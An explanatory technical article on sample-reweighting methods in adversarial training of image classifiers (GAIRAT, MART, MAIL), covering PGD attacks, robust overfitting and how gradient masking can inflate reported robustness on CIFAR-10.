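# Sample reweighting in adversarial training and the problem of gradient masking

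## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. Changes to a photograph that are too small for the eye to notice can often make a neural network put it in the wrong class. Adversarial training generates such altered images during training and trains the network on them with their correct labels. The standard form (standard AT) gives every training image's loss the same weight. Sample reweighting, also called instance reweighting, gives each image's loss its own weight, usually so that images close to the boundary between two classes count more.

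The best-known reweighting scheme is GAIRAT, from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020). The paper reported large gains against the usual attack, but GAIRAT later proved less robust than unweighted adversarial training under stronger attacks. Both results can be true of the same network, and understanding why requires knowing what adversarial training optimises, how the usual attack works and what a robustness figure measures.

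### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example for an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is another image $x'$, within a stated distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, that the classifier does not label $y$. Work on reweighting mostly measures distance by the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that under this norm every pixel may change at once, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

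Researchers usually test robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. An attack is usually allowed to change each number by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models trained for this setting.

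The limit on perturbation size is meant to ensure that changes leave an image's content intact, but it is slightly imperfect. In a small human study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people gave the original label to only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images; the rest no longer matched their labels. A perfect score is therefore not quite the right target, even for an ideal classifier.

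Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for the loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack returns. In practice the expectation is an average over $n$ training images, each with weight $1/n$, and reweighting schemes change those weights.

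### Logits, cross-entropy and the margin

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and it is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong.

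Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and ship, and that the true class is always cat.

| Image | Logits (cat, dog, ship) | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.41 | +1.0 |
| A, attacked | 1.2, 1.5, 0.1 | 0.373, 0.503, 0.124 | 0.99 | −0.3 |
| B, unaltered | 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.356, 0.322, 0.322 | 1.03 | +0.1 |

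The attack on image A raises the loss and turns the margin negative, so the two measures agree. They disagree on image B, which is classified correctly but has a higher cross-entropy than the misclassified image A. Cross-entropy depends on the probability the classifier assigns to the true class, so a classifier that spreads its probability over many classes can have a high loss without making a mistake.

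Attacks usually climb the cross-entropy all the same. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient with respect to the input:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

For unaltered image A, the coefficients are −0.335 on cat, +0.245 on dog and +0.090 on ship. A step along this gradient lowers the cat logit and raises the other two, so part of the step goes toward ship even though it is not a close competitor. When $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero. Some attacks instead maximize the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, which is the negative of the logit margin. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) preferred a margin objective in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* because logits respond more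 linearly than probabilities to changes in the input.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

1. Start at the original image plus a random perturbation inside the limit.
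2. Hold the network fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move that number up or down by the step size $\alpha$.
4. Project, which is the operation $\Pi$: set any number that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

A pixel with an original value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 with a step size of 2 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. It then stays at 128.

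Taking the gradient's sign suits the L-infinity limit because the limit applies to each pixel separately, and to a first approximation the loss rises fastest when every pixel moves by the full step. It also discards the size of each gradient entry, so an entry of 0.0001 moves its pixel as far as an entry of 10, and only an entry of exactly zero leaves the pixel in place.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2 levels, with seven steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. The 20-step version, PGD-20, became a common test of robustness. PGD extends the earlier fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of length $\epsilon$.

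Madry et al. based their case for PGD on experiments. For a handful of images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients, but granted that PGD might miss isolated, much higher maxima. They ran these experiments on networks trained either in the ordinary way or with their own objective, so the clustering would have to be checked again for a network trained on an altered objective.

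### TRADES

Several weighting methods start from a different objective, TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a classifier's robust error into two parts: its errors on unaltered images, and the correctly classified images that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. The training loss has a term for each:

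$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second compares the network's output on the original image with its output on a perturbed copy, without using the label, and so penalises predictions that change under perturbations within the limit. The factor $1/\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. They set it to 1 or 6 in their main experiments.

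TRADES adds a little random noise to $x$ before the inner attack begins. Without the noise, the attack would start at $x' = x$, where the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is exactly zero, so PGD could not take a first step.

TRADES, with $1/\lambda = 6$ and a larger network, reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's model. The difference of almost ten points seemed to come from a better objective.

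### Robust overfitting

Much of that gain depended on when training stopped. Ordinary deep networks tend to keep improving on test data, or at least not get worse, however long they train. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarially trained networks do get worse on attacked test data, an effect called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. The effect appeared on every dataset they tried, with a drop of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

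TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, matched the published TRADES figure. They also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation. Apart from adding unlabelled data, which gave erratic results, nothing clearly beat stopping early.

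The choice of epoch alone can change robust accuracy by eight points, so a new training method evaluated at its best checkpoint will look good beside a baseline evaluated at its last. Choosing the checkpoint by its test-set score, as these comparisons did, inflates the result slightly more. A separate validation set avoids this additional inflation.

### Robust accuracy is relative to an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so a reported figure is incomplete without the attack's name. Mądry and colleagues reported that a single CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under PGD-20. Accuracy fell from one attack to the next because each was better at finding changes to the images that made the network misclassify them.

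Ideally, robust accuracy would measure the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the limit. But a single CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted variants, far too many to check, so an attack samples only a few points along a path. If one of them fools the classifier, the classifier is not robust on that image. If none does, an adversarial example may still exist that the attack missed. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

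Uesato and colleagues put the same point in terms of loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the worst permitted inputs, and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta, a)$ its average loss on the inputs that attack $a$ finds. $\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\theta, a)$ can never exceed $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, and they call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Any such difference makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding test images doesn't reduce it. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, a held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate, which more data makes more precise.

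The amount by which reported robustness is overestimated depends on the model. When Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to Mądry's published CIFAR-10 model, its robust accuracy fell modestly, from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%. In the same evaluation, a defence by Pang and colleagues had 89.5% accuracy under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss but 0% under a gradient attack that used a different loss. An evaluator who had run only the first attack would have ranked this defence far above every other CIFAR-10 model in the comparison.

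### Gradient masking

A common cause of such gaps is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients an attack follows do not lead to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients, and showed a way round them. The attacker trains a substitute network on the target's outputs, attacks the substitute, and tries the resulting images on the target. This can work because masking leaves the target's adversarial examples in place.

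Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They sorted the causes into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time, which makes a single sample a poor estimate of the true direction. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence repeatedly feeds a network's output back in as input, which amounts to an extremely deep computation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other in part, using attacks built for each type. They judged that adversarial training with PGD did not cause gradient masking.

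Their phrase "obfuscated gradients" covers defences whose design makes masking inevitable, but training can also produce masking in a network of ordinary design. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues studied a network trained against a one-step attack. They pointed out that such a network can reach a low training loss either by becoming robust or by making its loss surface bend so sharply around each training image that a single gradient step leads in the wrong direction. The network they examined had reached the second solution. The directions of one-step and multi-step attacks on it were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary network. Its gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, so checking for vanishing gradients would not have revealed the masking.

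Overconfidence alone can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on voting data put all their probability on one class. The coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient became too small for the computer's number format, so the attack received gradients of zero.

Reweighting belongs with these last cases. It changes only the training loss, so the finished network has no added non-differentiable layer, randomness or loop. If PGD fails on a reweighted network for any reason other than robustness, the cause must be in the learned parameters.

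## GAIRAT: weighting by distance to the decision boundary

GAIRAT gives heavy weight to training images near the decision boundary and almost none to images far from it. Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues proposed it in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, an oral presentation at ICLR 2021. They argued that a network cannot fit all the adversarial examples used in training and that most of those examples soon stop helping, so concentrating on the rest should make the network more robust.

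### The capacity argument

A network of ordinary size, such as ResNet-18, can fit every unaltered image in CIFAR-10's training set. Adversarial training is much harder because the network has to give the right answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes with standard AT for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, and the networks still misclassified some attacked training images. Adding many more parameters reduced the error only modestly, while loosening the perturbation limit raised it sharply. At a limit of 16/255, ResNet-18 did not quite fit even the unaltered training images.

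The network may lack training time more than capacity. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough network, or long enough training, would bring the error close to zero. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) reached almost 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images with a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network 28 layers deep. GAIRAT's main results come from the slightly deeper WRN-32-10, so the capacity argument is weakest for the network that produced them.

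### Guarded and attackable images

The other half of the argument does not depend on a strict limit on capacity. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues call an image "guarded" if it lies far from the decision boundary, which makes it hard to attack successfully, and "attackable" if it lies close. When they trained a ResNet-18 with standard AT, the number of guarded images kept growing and jumped at epoch 30, when the learning rate was first cut. They argued that from then on, the network already classifies the attacked versions of most images in each update correctly, and that these images reinforce what it already does and outweigh the minority it still gets wrong. They attributed robust overfitting to this imbalance. Rice and colleagues had found that robust overfitting begins shortly after the first learning-rate cut.

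Later experiments partly support this diagnosis. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they left small-loss adversarial examples out of training, but not when they left out large-loss ones. Most of the harm came from examples whose loss had become small only after the learning-rate cut, which fits the jump in guarded images at that point. A small loss should often go with a large distance from the boundary, but the two are not the same. Yu and colleagues advised raising the loss of small-loss examples rather than discarding them, because discarding them shrinks the training set.

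Standard AT also fails to protect some of the images that most need it. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how a single update of adversarial training moved the decision boundary in two partly trained networks. The boundary moved closer to about 29% of the correctly classified images within 8/255 of it, even though the update had used those images.

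Attackable images do not necessarily deserve extra weight. Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to memorisation. They argue that some images lie naturally close to another class, and that a network that learns to label their attacked versions with full confidence may be learning noise. If so, extra weight near the boundary could do harm. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still calls the right treatment of such images an open question.

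### The blocking effect

One objection to explicit weights is that the loss already gives more influence to images near the decision boundary. In ordinary training, an image near the boundary or on the wrong side of it has a large loss and a large effect on the parameter updates, while an image far inside its own class has a loss near zero and little effect. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size $1 - p_y$, so it is sixteen times as large for an image with $p_y = 0.2$ as for one with $p_y = 0.95$. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, go further and use only the points at or near the boundary to determine its position.

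Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues replied that adversarial training weakens this signal. A network trained on the largest-loss examples an attack can find learns to prevent such examples from arising, which they called the blocking effect. The size of the loss then separates important examples from unimportant ones less well than in ordinary training, so a weight based on geometry has to supply the missing information.

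The effect can only be partial, because Yu and colleagues found considerable numbers of both small and large losses among adversarial training examples at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The loss therefore still carries some information, and GAIRAT's weights add to the unequal influence that cross-entropy already gives different examples.

### The algorithm

GAIRAT keeps the attack and the loss of standard AT and changes the average over training images:

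$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega(x_i, y_i)\, L(\theta, \tilde{x}_i, y_i)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the adversarial example that PGD finds for image $x_i$. The weights $\omega$ may not be negative, must average 1, and may not increase with the image's distance from the decision boundary. Computing that distance exactly is too expensive, so GAIRAT uses the geometry value κ, a count of how long the image withstands PGD. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows:

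1. Start PGD at the unaltered image and set κ to 0.
2. Before each of the $K$ attack steps, check the network's prediction. If it is still correct, add 1 to κ.
3. Take the step whether or not the prediction was correct. The point reached after $K$ steps is the adversarial example used for training.
4. Turn κ into a weight, with a function that falls as κ rises.
5. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch, multiply each image's loss by the result, and update the parameters.

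Counting κ adds almost no computation because PGD already runs the network at every step. An image has κ = 0 if the network misclassifies it before any attack, and κ = 3 if the third step is the first to cause a misclassification. With $K = 10$, an image has κ = 10 if the network still classifies it correctly after the whole attack, or if only the tenth step causes a misclassification, since the algorithm doesn't check the prediction after the last step.

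Images that the network misclassifies without any attack get the largest weight. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues mention the option of discarding such images as outliers if they lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, but did not pursue it. A mislabeled photograph would therefore get the largest weight for as long as the network kept predicting its true class.

Early in training, κ has little meaning because the decision boundary is still in the wrong place. GAIRAT therefore begins with a burn-in period of standard AT, in which every weight is 1. In the main experiments, the burn-in lasted 60 of 120 epochs, and reweighting began at the same epoch as the first learning-rate cut. A shorter burn-in gave higher accuracy under PGD and slightly lower accuracy on unaltered images. With a longer burn-in, the results were closer to those of standard AT.

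### The weight function

The function in the main experiments is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

The hyperbolic tangent runs from −1 to 1, so $w$ runs from 0 to 1. The parameter λ (unrelated to the λ in TRADES) sets how many attack steps an image must withstand before its weight drops. With $K = 10$, the expression inside the tangent is $\lambda + 5 - \kappa$, and lowering λ by 1 shifts the curve one step to the left.

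| κ | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000006 |

With λ = 0, the largest weight is about 22,000 times the smallest. With λ = −1 the ratio is about 163,000.

Suppose a batch holds ten images: seven with κ = 10 and one each with κ = 0, 3 and 5. Standard AT gives each image 10% of the total weight. GAIRAT with λ = 0 gives the κ = 0 image 40%, the κ = 3 image 40% and the κ = 5 image 20%. The seven guarded images (κ = 10) together get about 0.01%, so they have almost no effect on training. Setting λ to −1 raises the κ = 0 and κ = 3 images to 50% and 44%, and cuts the κ = 5 image to 6%.

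Because of the division in step 5, only the differences within a batch matter. If all ten images had κ = 10, each would get a tenth of the weight, as in standard AT.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues describe the function as a heuristic and leave the best choice of weights open. When they varied λ on a ResNet-18, lower values gave higher accuracy under PGD-20 and lower accuracy on unaltered images. An infinite λ makes all the weights equal and recovers standard AT. They also tried a linear function, $1 - \kappa/(K+1)$, and a sigmoid, $\sigma(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both gave lower accuracy under PGD-20 than the tanh function.

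The tanh function is the same sigmoid with its argument doubled. At λ = 0, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is 11 for the straight line, about 148 for the sigmoid and about 22,000 for the tanh. The tanh, the most extreme weighting of the three, scored best against PGD-20.

### Why κ is only a proxy for distance

For a correctly classified image, Xu and colleagues define the distance that GAIRAT would like to know as

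$$R_\theta(x) = \min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{such that } \hat{x} \text{ lies on the decision boundary}$$

GAIRAT's step count has been described as an indirect surrogate for an example's distance to the decision boundary. A specialised attack could find nearby boundary points, but running it throughout training required too much computation.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues approximate the distance by κ multiplied by the step size. In their main experiments, the step size was 0.007 and the perturbation limit was 0.031, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A pixel that PGD pushes in the same direction every time reaches the limit at the fifth step. An image with κ = 8 would have an estimated distance of 0.056, yet the attack has found an adversarial example no more than 0.031 away. In the upper half of its range, κ mostly reflects how long PGD spends searching within the limit.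 The weights also change fastest here, dropping from 0.88 at κ = 4 to 0.018 at κ = 7 when λ = 0.

The count also depends on the attack. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) follows one image through 50 steps of PGD. The loss stopped rising at about the fourteenth step and the network never misclassified the image, so its κ was 50, the highest possible value. A version of PGD that used momentum and chose its step size by a search made the network misclassify the same image at the fifteenth step. GAIRAT would have treated the image as thoroughly guarded only because ordinary PGD had got stuck.

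Wang and colleagues also object that κ takes only a few values, so images that differ greatly in how vulnerable they are share the same value. At κ = 10, they found a few images that were still at risk among the safe ones. GAIRAT gives images in that group almost no weight, so training does almost nothing to protect the ones at risk.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues supported the proxy by plotting a network's logits in two dimensions and colouring each training image by its κ. Images with low κ generally lay near the boundary between two classes, and images with high κ lay far from it. But the plot shows distances between the network's outputs, and as Xu and colleagues point out, a large gap between logits does not guarantee that the image itself is far from the boundary. A small perturbation could still cause the network to misclassify it.

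### Reported results

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and reported medians. They tested every network with PGD-20 and with PGD+, a heavier version that runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points. Both attacks used the same perturbation limit as training. The "best" checkpoint was the one with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test images, and the "last" came from the end of training.

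| Method | Unaltered, best | PGD-20, best | PGD+, best | PGD-20, last | PGD+, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 86.92% | 51.96% | 51.28% | 46.73% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | 85.75% | 57.81% | 55.61% | 53.76% | 50.32% |
| FAT | 89.16% | 51.24% | 46.14% | 46.79% | 45.80% |
| GAIR-FAT | 88.59% | 56.21% | 53.50% | 50.64% | 47.51% |
| TRADES | 84.88% | 56.43% | 54.33% | 53.31% | 50.11% |
| GAIR-TRADES | 86.99% | 63.32% | 56.77% | 60.65% | 52.70% |

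The first four rows use a WRN-32-10 with λ = 0. The two TRADES rows use a WRN-34-10 and a somewhat different training schedule, with λ = −1 for the weighted version, so they are comparable with each other but not directly with the rest.

GAIRAT's accuracy was 5.85 points higher than standard AT's under PGD-20 and 4.33 points higher under PGD+, but 1.17 points lower on unaltered images. The standard deviation across seeds was about half a point for GAIRAT and less for standard AT, so variation between seeds does not explain the gain. The choice of checkpoint does not explain it either, because GAIRAT was also ahead at the end of training, by 7.03 points under PGD-20 and 4.24 under PGD+.

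However, switching from PGD-20 to the heavier PGD+ attack lowered accuracy more for GAIRAT than for standard AT. At the best checkpoint, accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GAIRAT and 0.7 for standard AT. Part of this difference may come from choosing the checkpoint by its PGD-20 score, but the difference was even larger at the last checkpoint, where accuracy fell by 3.4 points for GAIRAT and 0.7 for standard AT.

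Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues also ran PGD with up to 100 steps and found that accuracy levelled off. This is good evidence that more steps would have lowered accuracy little further, but it does not rule out gradient masking, because PGD-20, PGD+ and the 100-step attack all follow the gradient of the same loss. Attacks that use the CW loss, rescale the logits or combine several methods later reduced GAIRAT's accuracy much further. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes weighted cross-entropy methods in general as vulnerable to AutoAttack.

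### GAIR-FAT and GAIR-TRADES

The same weights can be used in other forms of adversarial training. Friendly adversarial training (FAT), an earlier method from largely the same group, stops the attack soon after the network first misclassifies the image, instead of always running all the steps. The network then trains on milder adversarial examples and loses less accuracy on unaltered images. GAIR-FAT stops the attack as FAT does, counts κ along the way and weights the losses as GAIRAT does.

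GAIR-FAT beat standard AT by 1.67 points on unaltered images and by 4.25 points under PGD-20. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues conjectured from this result that greater robustness does not inevitably reduce ordinary accuracy, although many researchers had thought it did. The conjecture depends on the robustness gain being real, which has to be checked with attacks other than PGD.

GAIR-TRADES weights only one of the two terms in the TRADES loss, the one that rewards correct answers on unaltered images. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues reasoned that, because the TRADES attack ignores labels, all the information about the correct class comes from the unaltered image. An image with a high κ therefore has almost no influence through its label but still counts fully in the other term, which keeps the network's outputs stable.

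GAIR-TRADES has the highest PGD-20 accuracy in the table, 63.32%, but also the largest drop under the heavier PGD+ attack. Its lead over TRADES shrinks from 6.89 points under PGD-20 to 2.44 under PGD+. The extra steps and starting points in PGD+ remove almost two-thirds of the apparent gain, even though the attack still follows the same loss.

### The effect on robust overfitting

If guarded images cause robust overfitting, reducing their weight should reduce it. A ResNet-18 trained with GAIRAT ended with a lower error on attacked test images than one trained with standard AT, and a higher error on attacked training images, so the gap between training and test error was smaller. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit with other learning-rate schedules, with two other network architectures, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

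They also measured the size of the loss gradient at attacked test images. Under standard AT, the gradient jumped at each learning-rate cut, which they interpreted as the decision boundary becoming more twisted. They linked GAIRAT's smaller gradients to its better robustness. The measure is ambiguous, because multiplying every logit by the same positive constant changes the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary.

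The WRN-32-10 results show a smaller benefit. Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD-20 accuracy fell by 5.2 points for standard AT and 4.1 for GAIRAT. Accuracy under PGD+ fell by 5.2 and 5.3 points, so by this stronger test GAIRAT overfitted just as much. GAIRAT did peak later, at epoch 90 or 92, around the second learning-rate cut, while standard AT peaked at epoch 60 or 61, right after the first. On this network, the weights seem to have delayed robust overfitting but not prevented it.

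Adding the weights to FAT made the decline worse. Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD+ accuracy fell by 6.0 points for GAIR-FAT and only 0.3 for FAT, although GAIR-FAT started much higher and still finished ahead. A separate experiment on a ResNet-18 fits the theory better. When FAT stopped its attacks very early, the number of guarded images grew slowly and robust overfitting did not appear. Adding the weights then neither helped nor hurt, as one would expect if they help by limiting the number of guarded images.

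## Weighting by confidence or margin, and the case for favouring easier examples

GAIRAT scores an image's difficulty by the number of attack steps it withstands, but other methods score it more directly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed MART, which uses the probability the network assigns to the correct class. MAIL, from Wang and colleagues, uses the gap between that probability and the highest probability assigned to any wrong class. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) estimated each image's distance to the decision boundary and used it to set the size of the image's perturbation instead of its weight. The methods also apply their scores to different parts of the loss.

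| Method | Difficulty score | What the score sets | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIRAT | Attack steps withstood (κ) | Weight, by a steep tanh | Loss on the attacked image |
| GAIR-TRADES | κ | Weight, by a steep tanh | Label term, on the unaltered image |
| MART | Probability of the true class, unaltered image | Weight, 1 minus the probability | Term comparing the two outputs |
| MAIL-AT | Probability margin, attacked image | Weight, by a steep sigmoid | Loss on the attacked image |
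| MAIL-TRADES | Probability margin, attacked image | Weight, by a gentle sigmoid | Term comparing the two outputs |
| MMA | Estimated distance to the boundary | Size of the perturbation | The attacked image itself |

### MART

An adversarial example turns a right answer into a wrong one, so strictly speaking an image that the network already misclassifies has none. Standard AT attacks such images anyway and treats them like the rest. MART treats them differently, through this loss:

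$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(\tilde{x}_i) - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y_i}p_k(\tilde{x}_i)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x}_i)\big)\,\big(1-p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the attacked image, and λ is a constant that balances the terms (unrelated to GAIRAT's λ). The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and the second penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. In the earlier example, the network gives the attacked version of image A a probability of 0.373 for cat, the true class, and 0.503 for dog, so the first two terms are 0.99 and 0.70.

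The third term, like the second term of TRADES, penalises changes in the network's output, measured here by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Only this term is weighted. The weight is 0.05 for an image whose true class has a probability of 0.95, and 0.8 for one whose true class has a probability of 0.2. Because the weight depends only on this probability, a correct prediction made with low confidence also gets a large weight. For example, the network classifies image B correctly but gives its true class a probability of only 0.356, so the weight is 0.644.

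The first two terms are unweighted, so an easy image never drops out of training as it nearly does in GAIRAT. The KL term does not use the label, so it encourages consistent predictions around a misclassified image even if they are wrong. *A3T* (2022) describes the result as filling the space around such an image with new samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

### MAIL

Wang and colleagues designed MAIL to avoid two weaknesses of κ, which takes only a few values and depends on the path the attack follows. When they grouped training images by κ, groups with high values, such as 7 and 9, had nearly the same typical probability margin, and margins varied widely within each group. The two scores therefore disagree, but this comparison does not show which is closer to the true distance.

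The probabilistic margin is

$$\mathrm{PM}(x,y) = p_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y} p_j(x)$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the network is wrong. Wang and colleagues defined three versions:

- $\mathrm{PM}^{nat}$ is the margin on the unaltered image.
- $\mathrm{PM}^{adv}$ is the margin on the attacked image.
- $\mathrm{PM}^{dif}$ is the fall in the true class's probability between the unaltered image and the point on the attack's path that κ identifies.

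For image A, these are 0.42, −0.13 and 0.29, where the last value assumes that the attacked version in the example is the first one the network misclassifies. Wang and colleagues used $\mathrm{PM}^{adv}$ in their main experiments. They call the margin path-independent, which is true only in the sense that $\mathrm{PM}^{adv}$ does not depend on how the attack reached its final point. An attack that gets stuck will still end at a different point and make the image look safer than it is. Only $\mathrm{PM}^{nat}$ can be computed without an attack.

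The raw weight is a sigmoid of the margin, $\sigma(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta))$, where γ sets the slope and β is the margin at which the weight is one half. Training then rescales the weights to average 1. MAIL-AT, which weights the loss of standard AT, uses γ = 10 and β = −0.5, while MAIL-TRADES uses γ = 2 and β = 0. The table gives the raw weights for images at three margins, and each image's share of the total weight in a batch of only those three images.

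| Margin | MAIL-AT weight | Share | MAIL-TRADES weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 98.7% | 0.73 | 48.7% |
| 0 | 0.0067 | 1.3% | 0.50 | 33.3% |
| +0.5 | 0.000045 | 0.009% | 0.27 | 17.9% |

MAIL-AT gives an attacked image exactly on the decision boundary about 1/75 of the weight it gives one that the network clearly misclassifies. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of favouring images near the boundary. Over the full range of margins, the largest weight is about 3.2 million times the smallest in MAIL-AT and about seven times the smallest in MAIL-TRADES.

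MAIL-TRADES weights only the KL term, whereas GAIR-TRADES weights only the label term. A third version, MAIL-MART, applies the margin weight to MART's first two terms and keeps MART's own weight on the KL term. Like GAIRAT, all three versions weight all examples equally during an initial burn-in period, which lasts until the first learning-rate cut.

### What the weights add under different attacks

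Wang and colleagues trained each method five times on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and reported averages.

| Method | Unaltered | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| MAIL-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |
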